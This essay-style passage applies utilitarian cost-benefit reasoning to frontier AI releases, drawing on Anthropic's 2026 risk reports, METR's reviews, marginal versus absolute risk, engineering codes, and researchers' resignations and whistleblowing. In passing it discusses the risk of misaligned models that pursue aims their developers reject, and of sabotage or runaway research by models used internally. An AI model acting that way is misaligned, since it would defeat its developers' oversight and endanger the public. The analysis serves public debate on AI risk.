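In February, Anthropic described the benefits it can provide as a leading developer that other developers would not provide anyway. It can put extra effort into valuable uses, such as biology research and discounts of 70–75% for charities, develop safety methods that competitors may copy, and tell governments what AI can do. Anthropic concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", reasoning that the risks are low and that continuing keeps it in a position to provide these benefits. It reached the same conclusion in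 August, according to thezvi.

### Which quantities are numbers

Anthropic gives some figures for the benefits, such as the 10,000 scientists who used Claude's research connectors in four weeks. These figures measure activity, and it does not convert them into lives, money or well-being. Its risk ratings and final comparison are judgements expressed in words.

Anthropic comes closest to a full estimate for new biological weapons that could be far worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, it puts the chance that a given group or government tries to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per group. The overall range he reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times the per-group range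 at both ends, which would fit about ten such groups.

If such a weapon did $200 trillion of damage, ten times an assumed $20 trillion for COVID-19, the expected cost would be between $1 billion and $400 billion a year. thezvi thinks the probabilities are too low, especially for accidental release. Even if the probabilities are right, the decision about Claude depends on how much Claude adds to this risk, which Anthropic rates only in words.

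For misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developers would reject, Anthropic breaks the risk down with an expected-value formula:

Risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

But it fills in the formula with phrases rather than numbers. For example, it considers severe misalignment that is widespread but undetected "very unlikely", and the resulting harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If these phrases mean probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 90%, the chance of a catastrophe that safeguards fail to prevent is 1 in 100,000. If they mean 1 in 100 and 60%, it is 1 in 250, which is 400 times higher.

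A break-even calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose Anthropic's work is worth $100 billion a year to the world, beyond what other developers would provide. That figure and the value of $1 million per life in the last row are both invented.

| Catastrophe | Harm | Added yearly probability at which harm equals benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic like COVID-19 | $20 trillion | 1 in 200 |
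| A pandemic ten times worse | $200 trillion | 1 in 2,000 |
| The death of all 8 billion people | $8,000 trillion | 1 in 80,000 |

Most people would call a probability of 1 in 10,000 very low. On these assumptions, that probability would easily pass the test for either pandemic, but it would be eight times too high to pass for extinction, even if people not yet born are given no weight. A rating of "very low" therefore cannot show that the benefits exceed the risks.

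### METR's review of the February report

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of the February report on automated research. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, did so well on most of the company's tests that the results were uninformative. The conclusion that the risk was very low therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%.

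Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that the company pressed the five to change their minds, but asking only the people with worrying answers to reconsider can only reduce the number of worrying answers. The survey's wording may also have reduced it, since staff answered under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

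METR also found a gap in the argument. Ruling out full automation of research does not rule out the danger that AI could greatly speed up the work before it replaces every researcher, for example if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version, drops the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, but keeps the same main finding.

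The months of public use could not have justified releasing Opus 4.6, because they came afterwards.

By August, Anthropic had a better measure: the share of problems already solved in its own past work that a model can diagnose. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic chose both the test and the 85% figure, but outsiders can at least track how close models get to it.

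Anthropic has no current plans to release Model 2, but its staff use it "heavily", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model inside the company prevents most misuse by outsiders, but sabotage or runaway research could still start there.

### If competitors will release similar models anyway

Anthropic reports both marginal risk, with other developers' models as the baseline, and absolute risk. In the February report, absolute risk is the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and took similar precautions. This is close to what a rule utilitarian would assess.

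According to the argument from marginal risk, if four competitors are about to release equally capable models, criminals will have access to one whatever a fifth company does. By holding back, the fifth company would therefore deprive its customers of a useful product and make almost nobody safer. Koessler and colleagues object that each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

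An invented example with five firms shows how this can happen. If at least one firm releases a model, there is a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, and each model released adds another percentage point. Each model also produces $15 billion in benefits a year.

| Models released | Benefits | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
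| 1 | $15 billion | 6% | $60 billion | −$45 billion |
| 2 | $30 billion | 7% | $70 billion | −$40 billion |
| 4 | $60 billion | 9% | $90 billion | −$30 billion |
| 5 | $75 billion | 10% | $100 billion | −$25 billion |

Once four firms have released their models, the fifth adds $15 billion of benefits and only $10 billion of harm, so even a perfectly utilitarian firm should release it. If all five reason this way, the world ends up $25 billion worse off than if none had released a model. But if the others all hold back, a utilitarian firm should hold back too, because the first model does $60 billion of harm. No firm in the example is greedy, and the outcome depends only on what each firm expects the others to do. A firm that thinks the other four will either all release or all hold back should release only if it is more than 90% sure that they will release.

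Each firm could also truthfully report that it adds one percentage point of risk. The five figures would add up to 5%, although the public faces 10%, so half the risk would appear in no firm's report. This is a good reason for Anthropic to keep publishing absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Its policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

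When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint directors. Anthropic must also describe its competitors' models and safeguards, and report what it has done to encourage regulation.

A company that uses marginal reasoning to exclude risks that competitors would create anyway should exclude benefits on the same basis. Anthropic (2026) reports that security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. If a competitor's model could have done the same work, most of this benefit would have existed without Claude.

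Anthropic's stronger argument is that its presence makes other developers safer. In the example, a careful firm adds one percentage point of risk, so it would have to reduce the other four firms' combined 9% by about a ninth to keep the total unchanged, which is possible. Anthropic says that other developers now widely use some of its safety methods, and it supported a California AI safety law that passed.

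But its presence may also speed up competitors. They can train their models on Claude's answers or infer its methods, and Claude's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote in February that it is not obvious whether faster AI development increases or reduces risk overall. This uncertainty is the weakest point in its cost-benefit verdict, because the effect on other developers could be larger than every other item.

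Anthropic still acted alone after the change of policy. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Competitors' actions during the pause will provide some evidence of whether the collective action problem is as severe as Anthropic feared.

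### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case balancing

Other developers give benefits a smaller role. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta said it would consider benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release AI. But benefits cannot justify releasing a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, and Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one. The threshold for stopping development therefore depends on marginal risk, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack that a competitor's model already makes possible.

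The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harms, such as thousands of deaths, before OpenAI releases a model that has reached a capability threshold. It does not weigh the model's benefits against those harms. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

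A fixed risk threshold can block a model that would save many lives at little risk. Weighing benefits against risks avoids that mistake, but it depends on accurate estimates. When the risks and benefits are described in words rather than numbers, a company that wants to release a model will rarely conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. A threshold can force a company to wait. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities.

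Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of dangerous research automation in April and July 2026, and its definition for new biological weapons in May. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the research threshold if AI progress stays steady, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which has been hard to define.

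That is a reasonable explanation, but a company that redefines a limit as its models approach it gives outsiders little assurance. thezvi argues that companies should sometimes honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count. Alternatively, a company could apply a looser definition only to models it has not yet begun training.

The baseline for a threshold should stay fixed too. For new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new generation of models could look harmless because it would add only a little risk to the one before.

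The British ALARP rule sets an upper limit on risk that a cost-benefit analysis cannot override, and allows balancing below it. The same structure suits AI, but decisions about AI have to rely more on the limit than decisions about a gas pipeline do, because estimates of both harm and benefit are much weaker for AI.

### Who should make the judgement

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before the sale, a statement with more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, criticised the company's risk-taking. Even if courts made Anthropic pay for all the harm it caused, it could not pay more than it is worth. In a catastrophe that costs $20 trillion, it could cover at most 7.5% of the harm, and the public would bear the rest. Liability therefore cannot make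 the company's weighing of harm and benefit match society's.

thezvi points out that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about its own cost-benefit test, but he also praises it for revealing embarrassing failures that it could have hidden. Anthropic's staff know far more about its models than any outsider does. A regulator who punished every disclosure could also teach companies to stop looking for problems, as juries may have taught carmakers.

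Outside review is still limited. The policy requires it only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. The trust can also request a review, but it did not request one for the August report. METR reviewed the February report by agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the August report for METR, was subject to the same kind of veto and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic removed nothing from either review. In October 2026, it announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and that it would not be able to veto their reports.

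Better access helps outsiders check the estimates, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. With medicines, the manufacturer supplies the evidence and a regulator makes that decision. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

This would also address the problem in the five-firm example. A regulator with authority over all five firms would compare releasing five models with releasing none, and would block the releases. A national regulator might not, because if two of the firms were abroad and released their models anyway, allowing the other three to follow would improve the total from −$40 billion to −$25 billion. The regulator would then face the same problem as the firms.

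## Professional codes and the individual's choice

Most engineers and programmers decide whether to sign off on a test, keep a client's secret or take a particular job, not whether their company releases a product. A utilitarian can judge these choices by their effects and still doubt that calculating the effects each time is a good way to choose.

### Judging an act and deciding what to do

In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales distinguished a standard of rightness, which is an account of what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. The best procedure need not mention the standard. For example, an investor who wants the highest return will usually earn more by buying an index fund and leaving it alone than by trading whenever a share looks cheap.

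R. M. Hare built a theory on this idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow firm principles such as "keep your promises". At the critical level, they use full utilitarian reasoning, mainly to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Nobody has the unlimited knowledge and freedom from bias needed to do all their thinking at the critical level. In *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, Harris (2004) places the usual classroom methods at Hare's intuitive level. These methods include listing reasons for and against an option and comparing a doubtful gift with a clear bribe.

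Peter Railton made a similar point about character in 1984. His example is Juan, who travels to see his wife although the fare would do more good as a donation. If Juan were the kind of person who always donated the money, his marriage would suffer, and he might do less good over his lifetime. Railton concluded that a consequentialist can have good reason to keep commitments that sometimes lead to a worse act.

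### Why a utilitarian might want firm rules

Suppose an engineer is tempted to skip a required test 1,000 times over a career. In 100 of these cases, skipping it would save $10,000 each time. In the other 900, it would do $50,000 of harm on average. The engineer judges each case separately and is right 90% of the time, and so skips the test in 90 of the 100 good cases and 90 of the 900 bad ones. This saves $0.9 million and does $4.5 million of harm. Case-by-case judgement is better than a rule of always testing only if the engineer mistakes fewer than 2% of the bad cases for good ones.

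An engineer who knew these figures would not need the rule. Half of the apparent exceptions are mistakes, so skipping has a negative expected value even when it looks like a good idea. But few people know their own error rate, and those who stand to gain from an early release tend to err in its favour. They also often make these decisions the night before a deadline.

Rules help people trust each other's work, which is a reason to apply them even to someone with perfect judgement. Because a hospital can't check the reasoning behind every skipped test, it can more easily rely on a supplier that never skips one.

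Calculation may also change the person who does it. Whitbeck (2004), in *Investigating Professional Responsibility*, takes this point from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who objected to working out in advance when a great wrong might be justified. Whitbeck thinks such exercises harden people to the idea of committing one. She values professional codes because they can record what practitioners have learned about common temptations, but she doesn't treat them as complete.

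*Engineering Code of Ethics* (1991), a journal article, holds that most engineers lean towards utilitarianism and that codes usefully restrain them. On Hare's view, utilitarianism and the code need not conflict, because a utilitarian could have written the code.

### The collapse objection

Suppose the engineer knows that skipping the test this once would save lives. The rule "always test, except in a case exactly like this one" would then have better effects than "always test", and the same is true of every other beneficial exception. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that once rule utilitarians add all these exceptions, their rules recommend the same acts as act utilitarianism. If they refuse to add them, they face J. J. C. Smart's charge of "rule worship", since they follow a rule meant to do good even when breaking it would do more good.

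Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) contains the main reply to Lyons. The effects of a rule's general adoption include the effort of teaching it and the mistakes people make in applying it. Applied perfectly, "Test unless skipping does more good" would lead to the best act every time, but engineers who are right 90% of the time would do $3.6 million of net harm by following it. So the best rule for real people is not equivalent to act utilitarianism.

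This does not fully answer Smart, because the engineer in the example is not making a mistake. Hooker's own code includes a duty to prevent disasters, which overrides other rules and covers the most serious cases, but the engineer still has to judge what counts as a disaster.

Hare and Railton can accept that breaking the rule would be the right act here. They would add that a person with the best habits might keep it anyway, and that nobody should want those habits to be weaker. Derek Parfit called keeping the rule in such a case "blameless wrongdoing". That is awkward to tell an engineer, but it matters less in practice than in philosophy, because the engineer probably felt just as sure in many of the 90 cases that went wrong.

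### What the codes put first

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) last revised its code in 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) wrote its code for anyone who uses computing in a way that affects others. The Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) helped write the 1999 software code, and IEEE also has a much shorter code for all its members.

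| | The public | The client or employer | Confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Its safety, health and welfare are "paramount" | Engineers serve as "faithful agents or trustees" | Keep it secret unless the client consents, or the law or the code authorises or requires disclosure |
| ACM | The public good is "paramount" | Follow the organisation's rules unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to | Protect it unless it is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the code |
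| IEEE | Its safety, health and welfare are "paramount" | No general duty of loyalty | No general duty, although engineers must protect people's privacy |

All three put the public first, whereas a utilitarian would give the client's gains and losses the same weight as the public's. Taken literally, "paramount" would forbid any saving that adds even a tiny risk to the public, and no bridge or car meets that requirement. NSPE avoids the problem in part by requiring engineers to approve only documents that conform to applicable standards, so someone else has already decided how much safety is enough.

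When groups' interests conflict, the ACM code gives priority to the needs of the less advantaged. This prioritarian rule is another departure from utilitarianism.

Some clauses require professionals to weigh harm against benefit. If harm is an intentional part of a system, ACM's code requires those responsible to ensure the harm is ethically justified. ACM illustrates this with a fictional web host, Rogue, which refuses to remove criminals' software. Security specialists write a worm to destroy the software on Rogue's computers without permission. ACM finds this consistent with its code, provided that the specialists have tried other approaches first and take precautions to protect Rogue's honest customers.

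Other clauses do not allow members to weigh harm against benefit. ACM treats deliberately false claims, faked data and bribes as violations, and NSPE forbids engineers to falsify their qualifications, even to get a job in which they could do a lot of good. *Communications of the ACM*, the association's magazine, said that under the revised code members should promote good within constraints such as honesty.

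The ACM code still allows a member to break a rule for a compelling ethical reason, but the member must first consider challenging the rule through existing channels and must accept responsibility for the result. Hooker's exception for disasters is similar but does not include this requirement to accept responsibility.

### A client who wants a flaw kept quiet

In an invented example, a security consultant finds that a client's payroll software lets outsiders download the bank details of 500,000 workers. The consultant has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the client wants the consultant to say nothing until the software's next version comes out in six months. A theft would cost the workers $100 each on average, or $50 million in total.

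The consultant could instead report the flaw to a national cybersecurity agency, which would get the client to fix it within a month. Publishing the flaw would let customers protect themselves and halve the loss, but it would also show criminals where to look. Either step would cost $1.1 million, counting the rushed repair and the consultant's lost business.

| Option | Chance of theft | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Other costs | Total |
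|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 10% | $50 million | $5.0 million | $0 | $5.0 million |
| Tell the agency | 3% | $50 million | $1.5 million | $1.1 million | $2.6 million |
| Publish at once | 40% | $25 million | $10.0 million | $1.1 million | $11.1 million |

An act utilitarian would tell the agency, because reporting is $2.4 million better than silence. But the table doesn't count the effect on trust. If a typical security audit prevents $500,000 of harm, the advantage disappears once five firms decide against an audit because they no longer trust consultants to keep secrets. Nobody knows whether one report would have that effect.

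If the consultant could report the flaw anonymously and deny it afterwards, they would avoid most of the loss of trust. The calculation therefore favours lying to the client, at least if the lie is unlikely to come out.

The codes support the same option for different reasons, and they rule out the lie. NSPE requires engineers to notify the client and any other appropriate authority if their judgement is overruled where life or property is in danger. ACM requires members to report major risks to the appropriate parties. It allows them to disclose confidential information only to appropriate authorities, which suggests going to the agency rather than a newspaper. IEEE requires members to promptly disclose factors that endanger the public, but does not specify to whom.

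The two methods give different answers if the flaw is harder to find. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% with silence and 0.3% with a report. The expected cost is then $0.5 million for silence and $1.25 million for reporting, so the act utilitarian keeps quiet. Reporting becomes the better choice only when the chance of theft with silence is above about 3%. NSPE's duty to notify has no such threshold, so an engineer who thinks the workers' money is in danger has to report.

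That may waste $750,000 in this case. The rule is still defensible, because the person estimating the chance of theft has a client who wants a low number. Under the codes, the consultant must still decide whether a risk is "major" and which authority is "appropriate", but may not decide whether the client's money can outweigh the danger.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The codes are less helpful to someone deciding whether to take a job. Harris describes Larry, a Quaker engineer hired to design passenger planes, whose boss reassigns him to military fighters. Harris asks whether Larry's commitment to nonviolence forbids designing fighters as well as flying them, but he does not ask who would design them if Larry left.

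Bernard Williams made that question central in 1973 with the example of George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who cannot find work and whose family is suffering as a result. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a keener rival who would push it faster.

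Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should accept, since his family gains and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams disagreed, arguing that each person is specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that utilitarianism erases this by making George equally responsible for what his rival would do. George's opposition to such weapons is also part of what his life is about. If he has to drop it whenever other people's plans change which choice does the most good, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

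A utilitarian can add George's misery in the job to the total. Williams anticipated this and replied that if accepting is right, the misery is a mistaken feeling, so counting it misses the point. Railton gives a better reply. People with deep commitments may do more good over a lifetime than people who drop them on request, so a utilitarian could want George to be someone who refuses. But people can also use integrity as an excuse to avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer. Williams did not think integrity should always prevail. In a companion case, where a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting the twentieth, he thought the utilitarian answer, to shoot, was probably right.

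### What the replaceability argument assumes

According to the replaceability argument, only the difference a person makes counts. If someone else would do the job anyway:

Effect of taking the job = (M − R) − (m − r)

M is the good or harm I would do in the job, and R is what my replacement would do in it. The small letters, m and r, stand for what each of us would do otherwise. In the next table, the rival does one unit of harm a year in a weapons laboratory, while George does 0.6 there and would do none elsewhere.

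| Assumption | Harm if George accepts | Harm if he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The rival would otherwise do harmless work | 0.6 | 1 |
| The rival would otherwise fill an empty post at another weapons laboratory | 1.6 | 1 |
| The laboratory has only a one in three chance of filling the post | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| George becomes as productive as the rival | 1 | 1 |

The older colleague's argument works only in the first row. He knew who would get the job, but not what that person would do without it.

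The third row depends on the labour market. When one chemist refuses, the laboratory has to raise pay slightly, which attracts some people but leads employers to hire fewer. If a 1% rise in pay attracts s% more chemists and reduces the number of posts by d%, each refusal removes d ÷ (d + s) of a job on average. Treating a replacement as certain therefore assumes that s is extremely large. If s is 3 and d is 1, each refusal removes a quarter of a job. In a rare speciality where s is 0.5 and d is still 1, it removes two thirds.

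George is also preferable to his rival because he would do the job worse. An engineer who deliberately works slowly is not a faithful agent of the employer, so the codes would forbid the most reliable way to make the argument work. NSPE also forbids engineers to go into business with a firm they believe is dishonest, with no exception for someone who would behave better than the next person. That rule would not have helped George, because a weapons laboratory can be honest.

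### The 2026 dispute over working at AI companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped in George's position. If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

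On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He granted that researchers have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each company's claim that it has to win because only it would use the technology morally.

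Bengio offered an alternative, which matters because the formula includes what a person would do elsewhere. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, but he wrote that it lacked time and people. This means he was recruiting as well as advising. Even so, a researcher who leaves for LawZero does more good than one who simply quits.

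In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He took the job although he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought the only viable justification for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was that someone else might build it anyway.

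Carlsmith judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he did not base his decision to work there on that judgment. As a first approximation, he expected an employee to strengthen whatever the institution does, so working for a harmful one is usually harmful. Someone whose own work counteracts the harm can be an exception. He was also wary of stories in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

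Someone who uses the replaceability argument to discount the harms of their work must also discount its benefits, as a company must in its marginal reasoning, so the argument supports staying less than it first appears to. If an equally worried and able researcher would take over a safety post, the person who holds it adds little by staying and could do more at METR or LawZero. The case for staying is strongest for people whose skills are hard to replace and whose work makes models safer without making them much more powerful. Carlsmith thought his own background fitted that description, but hardly anyone doing ordinary work on making models more capable can claim the same.

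Bengio was also writing to many people. One resignation may change nothing, just as one firm's restraint achieved little in the five-firm example, but a thousand could slow a company down. Carlsmith considered this argument as applied to companies, that each company should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. He replied that some developers plan to keep building whatever the others do, so nobody's restraint influences them. That reply is weaker for employees, because even those developers need staff.

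Whoever uses the formula also has to estimate R, the harm a replacement would do. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that people there have a motive to think badly of competitors, because the more charitable they are, the harder it is to justify their own company's speed. Zarkesh recognised the full extent of this bias only after leaving, but also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run.

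People who leave Anthropic have a motive to think badly of it, and few people leave, so their testimony is not a fair sample either. As precautions, Carlsmith published his views before he started, kept the right to write freely on topics other than his own work at the company, and tried to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit. These steps make it easier for him to change his mind, but they can't show whether the first estimate of R was right.

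Resigning publicly can also draw attention to a risk. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, although calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies also contributed to the surge. This benefit probably shrinks with each further resignation. Employees can draw attention without quitting, too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

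### When to blow the whistle

Resigning quietly leaves the public no better informed. In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George proposed conditions for going public, in an article about the engineers who worked on the Ford Pinto. An employee may do so if:

- the company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public;
- the employee has reported the danger to a superior;
- the superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried every other channel inside the company.

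Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think disclosure will bring about the necessary change. The chance of success has to be worth the personal risk. De George concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public.

This resembles a utilitarian calculation but demands less of the engineer. Suppose an engineer has a 5% chance of saving ten lives by going public and would lose $1 million in earnings. The expected gain is half a life, or $7.1 million at the transport department's value, so an act utilitarian would require disclosure. De George would not, because a 5% chance is hardly a good reason to expect success. NSPE's duty to notify an authority doesn't depend on the chance of success.

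Michael Davis objected in 1996 that De George's theory fits real whistleblowers badly. Many reveal harm that has already happened, and few prevent any. His example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly argued against launching *Challenger* in 1986 and lost. He gave his damaging evidence to investigators after the seven astronauts aboard had died.

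Davis based the duty to speak out on complicity. In his theory, employees must reveal what they learned through their work if they justifiably and correctly believe that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. If Boisjoly had stayed silent, he would have helped his employer hide what it had done.

A case from Harris shows how much the theories differ. Harry finds that his company is dumping chemicals that may be dangerous into the lake that supplies the town's drinking water. The company employs half the town, and managers say that proper disposal would force the plant to close. De George would have Harry exhaust the internal channels and collect evidence that the water is harmful. For Davis, Harry's duty depends on his job at the plant. If he manages the waste, he is complicit, but if he cleans the offices, he has no duty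 under the theory, even if he knows the same facts. This is the theory's main weakness, because the people who drink the water need the warning just as much in either case.

Neither theory takes into account the jobs that would be lost if the plant closed. A utilitarian would count them, and might find that the town is better off with a small risk than with no employer. The managers' claim that the plant would have to close is a forecast that suits them, so it deserves suspicion.

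De George's conditions are hard for staff at AI companies to meet, because they would need documents proving a danger that has not yet happened. Some also had reason to fear speaking at all. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic once used secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it, though it has since given them up. Davis does not require a good chance of success, but he does require the employee's belief that the company is doing serious wrong to be true, and people like Bengio and Carlsmith disagree about whether it is.

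The replaceability argument does not excuse complicity either. If George helps to make a weapon, he is complicit even if his rival would have made it faster. Under Davis's theory, he could avoid further complicity by quitting, but only if the laboratory stops using his work. An AI researcher may find that condition harder to meet, because a company can keep using a training method long after its inventor has left.
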